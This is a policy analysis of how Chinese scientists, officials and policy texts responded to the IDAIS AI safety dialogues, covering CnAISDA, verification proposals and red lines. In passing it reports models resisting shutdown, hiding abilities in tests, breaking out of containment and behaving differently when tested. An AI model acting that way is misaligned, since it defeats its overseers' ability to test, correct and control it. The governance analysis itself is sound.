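Concordia AI has followed the dialogues more closely than the press has, and its coverage has been consistently favourable. But it has ties to the people involved. Concordia's Brian Tse signed in Shanghai, as its newsletter disclosed, and had earlier co-written a survey of alignment research with another signatory, Yang Yaodong. Concordia also wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

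Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* compares the Ditchley statement's requests with existing Chinese rules. China already had some of the procedures the signatories wanted, since companies had to register algorithms and undergo security reviews. Under a draft standard from October 2023, testers would have put 1,000 questions to a model and passed it if at least 90 per cent of the answers were acceptable. But these reviews covered matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, not whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control.

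Concordia AI also predicted that the standing of the Chinese co-convenors would make the proposals more appealing in China. The thin press coverage offers little support for this prediction, though their prestige could be just as influential through private advice to officials.

The same issue covered *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article by 24 scholars including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who later signed in Shanghai. The article warned that an irreversible loss of control could lead to the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity". Some of the Chinese signatories had thus put their names to a warning of "extinction", a word the Ditchley and Venice texts don't contain.

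Commenting on the Shanghai statement, AI Safety in China described "a growing consensus" among leading Chinese and foreign experts about the severity of extreme risks. The signatures alone can't establish this, because people who accept an invitation to a safety dialogue are probably worried already. Warnings from two WAIC speakers not listed as signatories are better evidence. In his first public comments on frontier safety, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the ministry think tank CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

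### Is the obstacle technical or political?

Two scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published essays in August 2026 that are relevant to red lines and verification. The centre isn't independent of IDAIS either, since Tsinghua AIR listed Fu Ying as the centre's director in 2024.

Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, a Chinese version of an article for the American magazine Foreign Policy, treated IDAIS as a limited success. Xiao, the centre's deputy director, thought the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals was the most promising subject for early cooperation between China and the United States. The two governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. These lists resemble the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, but they would cover what people do with AI, not what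 a system can do. Experts were already discussing many of the technical questions at IDAIS and elsewhere, so Xiao concluded that the main obstacles were "less technical than political".

Xiao also worried about the experts themselves. Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and Xiao wanted venues, online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without risking their reputations or future travel.

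Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, was much more suspicious of the language of AI safety. Dong's example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected institutions. An American firm had built the model, American institutions had written most of the standards for judging it, and access depended more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records. Dong argued that terms such as "safety case", "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" had "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", protecting some firms and making export controls look respectable.

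Dong doesn't mention IDAIS, but the criticism applies to it. All three terms have counterparts in the Venice statement, whose signatories also suggested tying market access to compliance. A government could use such a system to shut out foreign competitors. The signatories' best defence is that they wanted common standards and an international body, so that no one country would judge the others. That defence holds only if the body is actually international, and the signatories didn't settle who would run it.

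Dong nevertheless accepted in the essay that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. Dong wanted verification to come before trust, as in Cold War arms control, when states relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections. Under Dong's proposal, third parties would run repeatable tests on AI models before release. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model had run, what tools it had used and what it had done. Cryptography could prove some of this to outsiders without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

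Most of that is close to the Venice programme. The clearest difference is that Dong left out the verification mechanisms the Venice signatories wanted in AI chips. Chinese support for such mechanisms might be hard to win while American companies design so many of the most advanced chips.

Dong was also less optimistic than Xiao about the technical side. Verification is at an early stage, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a single certificate would prove little. Even good verification would not end the arguments over where to place red lines or whose test data to use. Dong seems to be right, since experts can discuss a technical problem for years at IDAIS without solving it, and a government that doubts the tests has a reasonable excuse not to sign anything.

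### Other doubts

One signatory, Zeng, expressed a reservation about red lines in the slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. The slides contrast "passive" risk prevention with an "active" effort to improve how humans and AI live together. Zeng didn't think the danger was exaggerated, and the slides also raise the possibility that an AI able to evolve by itself might exploit human limitations to reach its goals. Zeng seems to think that forbidding certain behaviour is not enough if AI eventually becomes powerful and changes itself.

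Searches turned up no China-based expert who attacked the IDAIS statements for overstating extreme risks, or who objected that development should come first. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the statements got so little coverage that few people had any reason to reply.

Those who spoke about development usually wanted safety to advance alongside it. Yao told Jin that people everywhere could live better with AI as long as safety governance was done well. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should improve in proportion. Supporters of rapid development could easily accept that rule, since it gives them no reason to slow down while safety research keeps pace. It is harder to apply when a developer's capabilities have already pulled ahead of safety. The Ditchley signatories would have required such a developer to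 satisfy a regulator before release, however long that took.

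## How did Chinese officials respond, and did policy follow?

Chinese officials met the scientists and, according to the organisers, welcomed their ideas, but no Chinese government document seems to cite an IDAIS statement. Official texts now discuss loss of control and early warning more openly than they did in 2023, but none of those compared below adopts the two requests easiest to check, registering models above a capability threshold and spending a third of research budgets on safety.

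### Meetings with officials

In March 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and discussed existential risks with them. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". But FAR.AI, which helped to organise the event, didn't name the officials, so outsiders can't tell which ministries they came from or whether they had any say over AI policy.

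The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* took the officials' attendance as a sign of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". This is probably right about the forum, since officials would hardly have joined a meeting with foreign scientists in Beijing if their superiors had objected. It is less convincing about the outcomes, because a government can also send people to a meeting to find out what the other side thinks.

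The contacts around the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 are better documented because the Chinese side published readouts. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members, met Hinton together with Andrew Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. During WAIC, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. In the passages AI Safety in China quoted, Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Hinton told Long that AI posed several safety risks and had to remain under human control.

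Neither readout specifies the risks they discussed. AI Safety in China said Hinton had probably raised loss of control, since he talked about it so much in public that week. That seems likely, but we still wouldn't know how Chen or Long replied.

Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC the day after the dialogue ended. He wanted AI to stay under human control and called for more agreement on how to balance development and safety. AI Safety in China found his main messages very similar to those of his 2024 speech, so there is no sign that the new statement affected them.

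No named official seems to have publicly cited an IDAIS statement either. But a citation could easily have gone unnoticed, because the government didn't publish Li's full speech and releases only summaries of the Politburo's study sessions.

### CnAISDA

A document that CnAISDA shared at its launch in Paris in February 2025 comes closest to citing the statements. It refers to "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" but doesn't name any. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reprints an excerpt in English and Chinese. The English version calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Both ideas appear in the Beijing and Venice statements. The Chinese version also mentions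 red lines and existential risks, but its call for early warning (预警) about such systems is much vaguer because it leaves out thresholds.

The resemblance isn't surprising, since many of the same people were involved. Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi all helped build CnAISDA. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch together. CnAISDA's member institutions include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and employees of all three have signed IDAIS statements.

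The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute gained support after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and some websites purported to represent a Chinese institute before one existed. The government chose a network, which avoided the need to select one group over the others.

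CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that CnAISDA had government support. AI Safety in China called this the first public confirmation by an official.

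Singer and colleagues considered CnAISDA "a significant victory" for the Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, but thought the government had probably backed it mainly to take part in global AI governance. Both can be true, since the experts and the state could want the same organisation for different reasons. But if they are right about the government's motive, CnAISDA's existence is weak evidence of how worried officials are.

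They also proposed a test: whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety at WAIC in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were mixed. CnAISDA ran the conference's first plenary on safety and released a new version of the companies' voluntary commitments, but Li's speech contained little new.

CnAISDA may also lose its role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In July 2026, countries signed the agreement in Shanghai to create that organisation. The organisation's main stated aim is to help developing countries catch up in AI, which differs considerably from the signatories' concerns.

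### How the policy texts compare

Five Chinese texts from 2025 and 2026 cover some of the same topics as the IDAIS statements. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains the company commitments, and Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) officially summarises the conference. The other three are the Action Plan and the laboratory's framework, which AI Safety in China summarised, and the latest framework from the standards body TC260, which MIRI quoted.

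| Text | Overlap with the IDAIS requests | Main gaps | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk testing, emergency response, sharing information about threats, more safety research | No red lines among the listed safety measures; no body named to carry them out | None; issued under WAIC's name |
| Company commitments, updated July 2025 | Safety teams, red-teaming before release, disclosure of a model's limitations | No red lines, spending share or outside approval | None; voluntary self-regulation |
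| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, July 2025 | Red lines and early warning indicators for most of the dangers named in Beijing | No separate line on power seeking | None; a guideline for developers |
| WAIC chair's statement, July 2026 | Human control, risk warning, guardrails for frontier models | No red lines, registration or audits | None; a summary of the conference |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Concern about self-improvement, deception and loss of control | The quoted passages ask for vigilance, not prohibition | Guidance, not law |

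The most promising part of the Action Plan is a proposal for shared testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise. The Venice signatories also wanted countries to be able to trust each other's safety claims. But AI Safety in China doubted that the plan would have much practical effect, because the central government hadn't issued it directly.

The company commitments cover more of the industry than IDAIS ever has. The original 17 companies included Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, none of which has had an IDAIS signatory, and five more companies joined in 2025. But each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines, whereas the IDAIS signatories in Venice wanted regulators to set the thresholds. The 2025 update added the misuse of AI in high-risk situations but did not define the frontier risks it referred to. Another likely model for the commitments is the set of pledges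 that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Singer and colleagues described the commitments as China's domestic version of those pledges.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework came closest to the signatories' proposals. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Much like the Venice proposal, it sets warning indicators below the red lines. However, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already suggested yellow and red lines at WAIC in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. Two of the laboratory's researchers then signed in Venice, so the dialogue may have taken the idea from the laboratory instead of the other way round.

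TC260 was the most specific of the official bodies. In September 2026 it wrote that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement and that its development might exceed "human anticipation and control". It also covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment. This is a marked change from China's first national AI security standards, which dealt with current harms, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term.

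Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026 has more political weight than any of these texts. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified it as his first known reference to loss of control (失控) in connection with AI. She wasn't sure he meant the term as AI safety researchers do. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change of tone and linked it to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. She added that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrates on their applications.

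### Registration and the one-third request

China's existing AI register differs from the one the signatories asked for. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers all public-facing AI products, according to Remler (2026) in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Registration depends on whether the public can use the product, not on how capable the model is. A weak chatbot therefore has to be registered, while a developer could presumably train a far more powerful model and use it internally without registering it. The register the signatories wanted would have covered the more powerful model.

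None of the five texts sets aside a third of AI research spending for safety. The Action Plan calls for more investment in safety research, and CnAISDA's Paris document encourages countries to increase theirs, but neither gives a figure.

The position on registration could still change. In November 2026 China was preparing safety standards for AI from development to deployment, and legislation on computing power, data and algorithms, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Rules on development could apply to models before their public release. The reports mentioned no timetable or capability threshold.

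### Hopeful and sceptical readings

MIRI collected statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists and concluded that China has consistently signalled its willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. In January 2025, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of the dangers of "reckless competition" between countries. But many of the statements were made at conferences and the United Nations, where it is easy to sound cooperative.

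MIRI also left out a less encouraging statement. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reported that in September 2026, a month before MIRI last updated its list, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked an essay on AI safety by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Amodei had also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, which Beijing was bound to resent, so the rebuke doesn't show that Chinese officials reject the risks. Later that month, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. China and the United States agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, a small bilateral version of what the Venice signatories had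 wanted for all countries, but neither agreed to slow down.

Remler, writing for CNAS in June 2026, was much more sceptical and described China's AI governance as "an instrument of political control". China's requirement that AI systems reflect "socialist core values" is good evidence for his view. He also pointed out that TC260's 2025 framework counted "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in the same framework, which evidently covers both social order and loss of control. Remler wrote before Xi's WAIC speech and TC260's 2026 framework, two of the best pieces of evidence for the hopeful view.

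Even if Remler is right about the motive, the concern could be genuine. A party that tolerates no independent centres of power has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. The motive matters more for cooperation, because foreign governments might be willing to share tests for self-replication but would not want to help measure threats to the Chinese social order.

### Did the dialogues influence policy?

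The dialogues may have had some influence through their participants. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that academics in China often sit on government advisory bodies and tend to have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. Yao or Xue could pass on an idea in a private meeting without any official text ever mentioning IDAIS.

Similar wording isn't enough to show that the statements influenced policy, because much of the shared language is older than the dialogues. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue chaired that committee, so he was working on the idea two years before the Ditchley meeting. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations said people should be able to "press the stop button at critical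 moments". The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated the demand for human control, is dated 20 October 2023, 11 days before the Ditchley statement came out.

Chinese officials and scientists also addressed AI safety through other channels. The day after the Ditchley statement appeared, a Chinese vice minister attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to the international scientific report that came out of that process. Yao and Xue had already made the one-third request to technology companies in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, shortly before the Ditchley meeting.

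Some of the resemblance may come from ordinary Chinese administrative language. In July 2024, the Party's leaders called for oversight of AI safety in a passage on public safety, where they also called for monitoring and early warning of biological risks. Officials who write about early warning for AI may be borrowing from disaster planning, not from the Venice statement. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an English translation can make a text about cybersecurity or political stability look closer to the IDAIS statements than it is.

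The Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025 shows how hard influence is to trace. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought the session suggested that the experts behind CnAISDA might be influencing China's leaders. But Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that month, has not signed any of the IDAIS statements. Gao Wen of Peking University, who led the Politburo's only earlier session on AI, hasn't signed one either, though he warned in a 2021 paper that self-improving AI would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures.
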